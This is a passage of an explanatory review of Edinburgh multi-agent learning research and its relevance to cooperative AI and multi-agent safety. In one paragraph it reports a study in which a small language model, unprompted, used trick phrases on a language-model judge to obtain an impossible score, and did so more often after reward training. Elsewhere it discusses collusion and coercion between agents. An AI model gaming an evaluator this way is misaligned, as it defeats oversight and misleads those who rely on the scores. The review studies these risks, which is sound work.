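
The first printing, released in December 2024, sold out, and China Machine Press has published a Chinese translation. Albrecht taught a summer course based on the book at the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute in Barcelona, and the recordings are online. Herrmann and Abel's 2025 lectures in Edinburgh drew on slides by the book's authors. Both courses show that the material works for teaching, but both had close ties to the authors.

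The website includes praise from five well-known researchers, including Andrew Barto, a founder of reinforcement learning, and Stone, Albrecht's former supervisor and co-author. MIT Press asked for these endorsements, so they are weaker evidence than independent reviews would be.

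## What the work contributes to cooperative AI and multi-agent safety

The textbook does not cover safety, but two research agendas from outside Edinburgh describe problems the Edinburgh work could help with. One is about how AI can help people and machines cooperate, and the other is about how groups of AI agents can fail.

### Two research agendas

In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, researchers at DeepMind, Oxford and Waterloo proposed a field that would help people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare (Dafoe, Hughes et al., 2020). They distinguished it from alignment, which aims to make a machine's preferences match what its owner intends. Cooperative AI takes preferences as given and studies how several parties, none of whom has priority over the others, can all do better.

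They name four capabilities that cooperation needs: understanding other agents, communication, commitment (making promises that others can rely on) and institutions, such as norms and laws. A small game illustrates the need for understanding. Two researchers, Row and Column, each choose to work on problem C or problem D. Row's payoff comes first:

| | Column chooses C | Column chooses D |
|---|---|---|
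| Row chooses C | 1, 1 | −0.1, 0 |
| Row chooses D | 0, 0.5 | 1, 0 |

Column does better with C whatever Row does, so Row should choose C too. But without knowing Column's preferences, Row will choose C only if Column seems more than about 52% likely to do so. Otherwise Row chooses D, and they get 0 and 0.5 instead of 1 each.

Most of the Edinburgh work concerns this kind of understanding, and it contributes much less on commitment. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, a player could secure cooperation with a binding promise to cooperate if and only if the other player does. HBA can predict what the other player will do, but it has no mechanism for making such a promise.

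Dafoe and colleagues also called for more research on mixed-motive settings, where interests partly agree and partly conflict. The early Edinburgh experiments included many games of this kind, but the later deep-learning work mostly used tasks with shared goals.

The second agenda, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), is a report from the Cooperative AI Foundation with 44 authors, none of whom gave an Edinburgh affiliation. It divides failures into three kinds:

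- Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same goal fail to achieve it together.
- Conflict occurs when agents with different goals miss an outcome that would be better for at least one of them and worse for none.
- Collusion occurs when agents cooperate although they ought to compete, as when pricing programs keep prices high.

To demonstrate miscoordination, Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules and another on Indian ones. In a simulation, an ambulance approached the two from behind on a two-lane road. One copy had learned to pull over to the right and the other to the left, and they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 trials. Two copies without the extra training failed in 2. The result shows that two competent agents can fail together because each follows a different convention. It doesn't show how common such failures would be, because the researchers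 chose rules that clash.

The table matches the three risks with the Edinburgh work.

| Risk | Work that bears on it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | HBA, LIAM and GPL for modelling partners; BRDiv for varied training partners | Tests with partners that learn, and with advanced agents |
| Conflict | HBA in the Prisoner's Dilemma; fairness rewards for unequal agents | Bargaining, threats and binding promises |
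| Collusion | Almost nothing | Ways to detect and prevent unwanted cooperation |

Collusion is already a practical concern. German petrol stations began to adopt adaptive pricing programs widely in 2017, and Hammond and colleagues cite a study that found a 28% rise in margins where two stations competed. GPL would be poorly suited to detecting collusion because it assumes that other agents choose their actions independently in a given situation. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's correlated posterior is closer to what an investigator would need because it can learn correlations between agents' types, although they designed it to predict other players rather than to detect collusion.

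Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about others, though it may persist where agents have only a split second to decide or where communication is impractical. They warn that conflict and collusion may get worse as agents become more capable, because in those cases the agents' goals work against the desired outcome. If they are right, the Edinburgh work is strongest on miscoordination, the risk most likely to shrink as agents improve.

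Both agendas draw on this literature. Hammond and colleagues refer readers to Albrecht and Stone's survey for an overview of agent modelling and cite a 2022 paper by Fosong and colleagues on coordination after little contact. Dafoe and colleagues cite a survey that is probably Albrecht and Stone's and thank Stone for his comments. These citations show that both groups found the work useful as background, but not that its algorithms have made any deployed system safer.

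### When equal rewards are unfair

A sequential social dilemma spreads a social dilemma over many steps, so that cooperating means following a certain kind of policy instead of making a single move. In a shared orchard, for instance, everyone does better if nobody strips the trees, but each agent gains by picking more. One remedy, inequity aversion, penalises agents for unequal rewards. With $N$ agents, it changes agent $i$'s reward from $r_i$ to

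$$\hat r_i=r_i-\frac{\alpha}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(e_j-e_i,0)-\frac{\beta}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(e_i-e_j,0)$$

where $e_i$ is a running total of agent $i$'s rewards that gives recent ones more weight. The number $\alpha$ sets the penalty for having less than others, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for having more.

*Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025) points out that fairness concerns how agents share returns, not how large the returns are. A group can therefore become more equal by lowering the returns of its better-off members.

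Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026) found in *Fairness over Equality* that penalising inequality can even encourage defection when agents differ. Demir was at Izmir University of Economics and Edinburgh, Aydın at Middle East Technical University and Utrecht, and Kale-ab Tessera and David Abel at Edinburgh. Albrecht listed DeepFlow as his affiliation.

Their example is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the payoffs are years in prison. Player 2 has a previous conviction, which adds five years to every sentence:

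| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | −1, −6 | −3, −5 |
| Player 1 defects | 0, −8 | −2, −7 |

If player 1 cooperates, player 2 saves one year by defecting. In a single-round game with inequity aversion added ($\alpha=1$), player 2's reward falls to −11 when both cooperate, because it is 5 years worse off than player 1. If player 2 defects, the gap is only 2 years and its reward is −7. The fairness penalty therefore raises its gain from defecting from 1 to 4.

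Demir and colleagues made three changes:

1. They compare each agent with its own possibilities. The running total becomes $(e_i-e_i^{\min})/(e_i^{\max}-e_i^{\min})$, where the minimum and maximum are the lowest and highest totals the agent has had so far.
2. They give each agent its own weight for the fairness penalty, so that agents with more power over the environment have a stronger reason to cooperate.
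3. They let agents rely on local information. An agent learns how well the agents in view are doing, and gets the latest news about the others from them.

On the new scale, mutual cooperation in the example gives both players 0.67 and brings no penalty. If player 2 defects, it gets 1 and player 1 gets 0, so the penalty now falls on the defector. With $\beta$ above 1, player 2 does better by cooperating.

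The researchers tested the changes in two games, with ten training runs for each method. In Coins, one agent earned 0.5 for any coin and the other earned 1.5. When an agent took a coin of the other's colour, the other lost 3 points if it was the high earner and 1 if it was the low earner. Ordinary independent learners took every coin they could, and their average return fell to zero, because if each agent takes one coin of each colour, together they gain 4 points and lose 4. Inequity aversion led to some cooperation, but only the modified version led both agents to collect just the coins of their own colour.

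In Harvest, ten agents picked apples that grow back only if enough other apples remain nearby. Agents could zap each other, which removed the target from the game for 25 steps. Five agents earned 0.5 per apple and the other five earned 1.5. With inequity aversion, the low earners were penalised so heavily for falling behind that they stopped moving, and the high earners took the remaining apples. A similar method, social value orientation, led the low earners to target the high earners with zaps, because this narrowed the gap. With the three changes, both groups cooperated and the targeted attacks stopped. The changes also helped in versions where all agents earned the same per apple but some had more powerful actions, such as a wider zapping beam.

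These experiments make a good case against comparing raw rewards. They provide less evidence about each of the three remedies, because the researchers tested them all together. The researchers also set the weights by hand. In Coins with unequal rewards, they multiplied the inequity penalty by 12 for the high earner and by 4 for the low earner. A designer who doesn't know which agents have an advantage couldn't choose such weights, and the researchers suggest learning them instead. The exchange of news depends on honest reports, which agents with conflicting interests may have reason to falsify.

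Hammond and colleagues raise a broader objection. They include inequity aversion among the dispositions that have improved cooperation in simulations, but they doubt that changing agents' objectives will help much when private, self-interested companies develop the agents independently. A company has little reason, for example, to penalise its trading program for earning more than its rivals.

### Deciding whether to cooperate

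Ad hoc teamwork usually assumes that cooperation is worth attempting, but a stranger may have different goals. *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (Taylor-Davies, Bramley and Lucas, 2026) gives the example of sharing travel with a friend, which makes sense "if you have the same destination". All three researchers were at Edinburgh, in Informatics and Psychology, and Albrecht was not an author.

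They define the goals worth pursuing as

$$G^{*}=G^{\text{learner}}\cap\big(G^{\text{teammates}}\cup G^{\text{solo}}\big)$$

A goal is worthwhile if it rewards the learner and if either a teammate shares it or the learner can achieve it alone. Suppose a level-1 learner in a foraging task wants apples and has a level-1 teammate. The learner can collect a level-1 apple alone, so that goal is always worthwhile. Collecting a level-2 apple takes both agents, so it is worthwhile only if the teammate also wants apples. If the teammate wants oranges, the learner will wait beside the level-2 apple without being able to collect it.

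Their method, GRILL, separates choosing a goal from carrying it out:

1. A network studies short records of rule-following agents at work and sorts them by apparent goal, without receiving any goal labels. From these records, it learns which actions lead to each goal.
2. The learner then uses reinforcement learning only to decide which goal to pursue.

A variant, GRILL-M, adds a teammate model almost identical to LIAM's. The researchers compared both versions with LIAM, another modelling method called OMG, and PPO, an ordinary reinforcement learning method, using 20 training runs and two tasks. One task was foraging with three kinds of fruit. In the other, two agents could meet in a corner for a reward of up to 1 each, or an agent could go to the centre alone for 0.2.

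GRILL and GRILL-M earned more reward than the other methods overall, with a large lead in foraging. There, GRILL pursued worthwhile goals more than 90% of the time, whether or not its teammate shared its goals, while the other methods sometimes went for fruit that brought them no reward. However, GRILL was slightly more likely than the others to miss a chance to cooperate. In the corner task, when the agents had no goals in common, PPO chose the correct square less than 30% of the time because it kept going to corners where nobody would join it.

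The teammate model helped more when the learner had less information about other agents' goals. Each agent displayed a cue to its goals, with some random noise. In foraging, the model raised average returns by 5.5% when the noise was low (variance 0.05), by 95.2% when it was high (variance 1), and by 142.6% when there was no cue. This is some of the clearest evidence in the Edinburgh work that agent modelling is most useful when a stranger's goals are hidden.

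However, the cue was always accurate, and the teammate never gained by misleading the learner. The tests also involved only two agents, both of which could see everything. The results show that a learner can avoid pointless attempts to cooperate, but not that it can recognise a partner that pretends to share its goals.

### When a teammate turns hostile

A robot on a team may break down, or an attacker may take control of it. Engineers call this a Byzantine failure when the faulty member could do anything and the others don't know which member it is. *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) treats this problem as one of Harsanyi's Bayesian games, in which no agent knows the others' types. The researchers, from Beihang University, Peking University and other Chinese institutions, cite HBA as related work but point out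 that ad hoc coordination assumes common goals, whereas their attacker works against the team.

In their model, each agent is either cooperative or hostile, and a hostile agent does whatever hurts the team most. The cooperative agents choose the joint policy $\pi$ that achieves

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim p(\theta\mid H)}\Big[\min_{\hat\pi}V_{\theta}(\pi,\hat\pi)\Big]$$

where $\theta$ says which agents are hostile, $p(\theta\mid H)$ is the posterior after history $H$, $\hat\pi$ is the hostile policy, and $V$ is the team's expected return. Unlike HBA, the method needs no written policy for a hostile agent, because it plans for the worst.

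Earlier methods planned for the worst using fixed beliefs about who might be hostile. In the foraging example with a safe payoff of 2, suppose a cooperative partner comes to the level-3 item with probability 0.8 and a hostile one never comes. If the partner is hostile with probability $b$, going to the level-3 item has an expected payoff of $2.4(1-b)$, so the learner should go only if $b$ is below 1/6. A learner that always assumes $b=1/4$ never goes, while one that updates its beliefs goes as soon as it has seen the partner come once, because a hostile partner would not have come.

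A cleverer attacker could seem cooperative by coming at first, then stay away later. Li and colleagues allowed for this by training the attacker against the team's finished policy. They proved that a team that updates its beliefs eventually does at least as well against a worst-case attacker as one that relies on fixed beliefs. The proof requires the beliefs to settle on the truth, which may not happen if an attacker acts cooperatively for long periods.

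They tested the method in a small matrix game, in foraging with four agents, and in a StarCraft battle of four units against three. They attacked each member of the team in turn. The method did about as well as a version that always knew which agent was hostile. In one StarCraft game with a team trained using an older method, an attacker lured two members out of the battle, leaving their last teammate to face three enemies. Agents trained with the new method shielded weak teammates and concentrated their fire. Over a wider range of disturbances, including random actions and distorted observations, they earned about 6% more than the comparison methods in the first two tasks and 25% more in StarCraft.

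The tests allowed only one attacker, which never changed sides, and the other agents had all trained together. A team that classifies every agent as either a teammate or an attacker might mistake a cooperative newcomer that behaves unusually for an attacker. None of the tests included such a newcomer, so the method protects a team that has trained together but doesn't solve ad hoc teamwork with possible attackers.

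Later methods for generating partners differ in how much hostility they prepare agents for. L-BRDiv allows partners that sabotage the game, whereas Lauffer and colleagues designed their method to exclude them.

Hammond and colleagues reported a different kind of hostility, in which a language model attacked another model without being told to. They trained a small model, Llama 2 7B, on 120 texts mentioning that certain phrases can trick a language model into giving any score. They then asked it to write film reviews for a judge that gave scores from 0 to 10. When it believed the judge was a language model, it used the trick successfully in about 4% of cases and received a score of 1,000. When it believed the judge was a person, it never tried. The attempts quickly became more frequent during further training that rewarded high scores. The model is old and small, but whether it cheated depended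 on a simple belief about the other party.

### Does better modelling make agents safer?

The case for agent modelling is that agents cause fewer failures if they can predict and adapt to one another. Hammond and colleagues consider this ability especially valuable when agents can barely communicate. The maze experiments by Davidson and colleagues suggest that skill at a task doesn't guarantee skill at doing it with a partner. On this view, developers need to train and test cooperation with strangers as a separate ability.

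Dafoe and colleagues warn that the same ability can be used to coerce others. Understanding another party's weaknesses helps an agent threaten or deceive it. An agent that learns to recognise honest messages also learns what makes a lie convincing, and an agent that can make credible promises can also make credible threats.

HBA illustrates the problem because it maximises only its own payoff. In the exhibition experiment, this led it to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, since many visitors seemed likely to retaliate. But its list of types also included "always cooperate", and the best response to a player of that type is to always defect. With ten rounds left, defecting against such a player earns HBA 50 points and the player none, while cooperating earns each of them 30. Against a tit-for-tat player who has cooperated so far, always defecting earns HBA 14 points and cooperating earns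 it 30. If HBA had to choose between always defecting and always cooperating, it would defect once it assigned a probability above about 44% to facing the "always cooperate" type.

The Rock-Paper-Scissors results support the same conclusion, since HBA won more often by detecting people's habits sooner. Whether modelling helps or harms the other party depends on the game and the agent's objective, and a more accurate model doesn't change either of them.

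Deeper reasoning about others can also prevent cooperation between equals. Dafoe and colleagues give the example of a Prisoner's Dilemma with a known number of rounds. Each player should defect in the last round, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the one before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Players who reason through every step defect immediately, but players who look only a few steps ahead may cooperate for most of the game.

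Dafoe and colleagues nevertheless expect large and widely shared gains in cooperative ability to do more good than harm, for three reasons:

- Cooperation directly benefits those who take part, and harm to outsiders is a side effect.
- Gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out when everyone has them, just as two chess players who both train stay about equal.
- In both biological and cultural evolution, larger cooperative groups seem to have done better than smaller parasitic ones.

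They present this as a hypothesis. The argument about chess players is weakest for agent modelling because it requires both sides to improve, and a person dealing with a program has no such program unless somebody provides one. Hammond and colleagues call this problem "agentic inequality", meaning that people with stronger or more numerous agents may be able to exploit everyone else.

Dafoe and colleagues also suggest favouring abilities that help cooperation more than coercion. Sending simple messages may be one such ability, since an agent can ignore a channel that doesn't benefit it. Agent modelling doesn't offer the same protection, because an agent can't easily stop others from learning from what it does.

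Researchers also disagree about whether results from small games apply to advanced AI. Hammond and colleagues write that most work on coordination between agents with little prior contact has used relatively simple games in which the agents have common interests. They also found that methods by which learning agents reward one another for cooperating had not really transferred to language-model agents. Unlike the agents in foraging games, an advanced agent can negotiate, lie, write software and copy itself.

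One reply is that some failures seen in small games later appeared in language models. Agents trained separately in the lever game fail when they play together because each has its own convention, and the driving models failed for much the same reason. In a benchmark called GovSim, groups of language models shared resources such as a lake full of fish. Even the best of the 15 models tested kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of cases. Hammond and colleagues note that this matches findings from years earlier, when much simpler learning agents were tested in sequential social dilemmas. The language models were from 2024 or earlier, so the percentage is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

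This supports using small games to find problems. It is much weaker support for the solutions, which may depend on features that only the small game has. HBA needs a list of types, GPL needs training partners like those it will meet, and the fairness rewards need every agent to accept them. The statistical test that lets a learner reject its model of a partner is more likely to work outside small games, since it needs only the model's predictions and the partner's actions. But it was unreliable with partners that adapt, as advanced agents certainly do.

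The evaluation methods may transfer more easily than the algorithms. Hammond and colleagues criticize developers for still testing AI systems in isolation and call for tests with varied partners. Ad hoc teamwork researchers already run such tests, swapping one member of a team and holding back some partners until the end. A developer could test language models the same way without adopting any of the learning methods.

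### The group's own statements on safety

Albrecht's recent papers discuss safety more directly than his early work did. According to the group's *Publications* page, Jae Hee Lee, Anne Lauscher and Albrecht wrote a 2026 position paper, *Towards Ethical Multi-Agent Systems of Large Language Models*. They propose to study such systems with mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network's behaviour by examining its internal workings. They set out three tasks:

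- evaluating ethical behaviour in single agents, in their interactions and in the whole system
- finding the internal mechanisms behind behaviour that emerges when models interact
- adjusting a small share of a model's parameters to correct its behaviour without making it less capable

This is a marked change from HBA and LIAM, which observe the other agent from outside. Looking inside two agents could reveal whether they behave alike for different reasons, which observation alone can't show. But an outsider usually has no access to the internals of another company's model, so the approach suits developers better than agents that meet for the first time. The paper is a research agenda and doesn't show that the three tasks are feasible.

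*ARCANE* (2026), by Charlie Masters, Marta Grześkiewicz and Albrecht, concerns how agents can follow the wishes of the people they work for, which it represents as a rubric, a list of checkable criteria with weights. If a client gives "the figures are correct" a weight of 3 and "the report is under two pages" a weight of 1, a long, correct report scores 3 out of 4 and a short, wrong one scores 1. The client can reverse the weights, so that the short report scores higher, without retraining the agent. The system learns to write such rubrics from labelled examples, of which the researchers used 219.

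People can read and correct a rubric, which is an advantage over a reward hidden in a neural network. But an agent can score well on a rubric that leaves out something important. In Dafoe and colleagues' terms, ARCANE mainly addresses alignment, because it helps an agent serve its own client. It doesn't settle what should happen when two clients' agents have incompatible goals.

Another 2026 paper from the group, by Balint Gyevnar, Christopher Lucas, Albrecht and Shay Cohen, addresses trust with AXIS, a method for explaining why an agent acted as it did. A language model queries a simulator, for example about what would have happened if another car had not been there, and writes an explanation from the results. In ten driving scenarios with five language models, AXIS raised the perceived correctness of explanations by at least 7.7%. It also improved predictions of the agents' goals by 23%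 for four of the models. An outside language model evaluated the explanations, so these figures don't show that people would understand the cars better or trust them more appropriately.

Sharmita Dey, Robert Riener, Strahinja Dosen and Albrecht argued in *Science Robotics* in 2026 that large robot models should learn with people and other robots, not merely for them. They list six design pillars, including partner modelling, adaptation to norms, and a memory that tracks trust. Most of the six would help a robot understand and work with its partners. Adaptation to norms comes closest to limiting how the robot may use what it learns about them, but it would do so only if the norms forbid manipulation.
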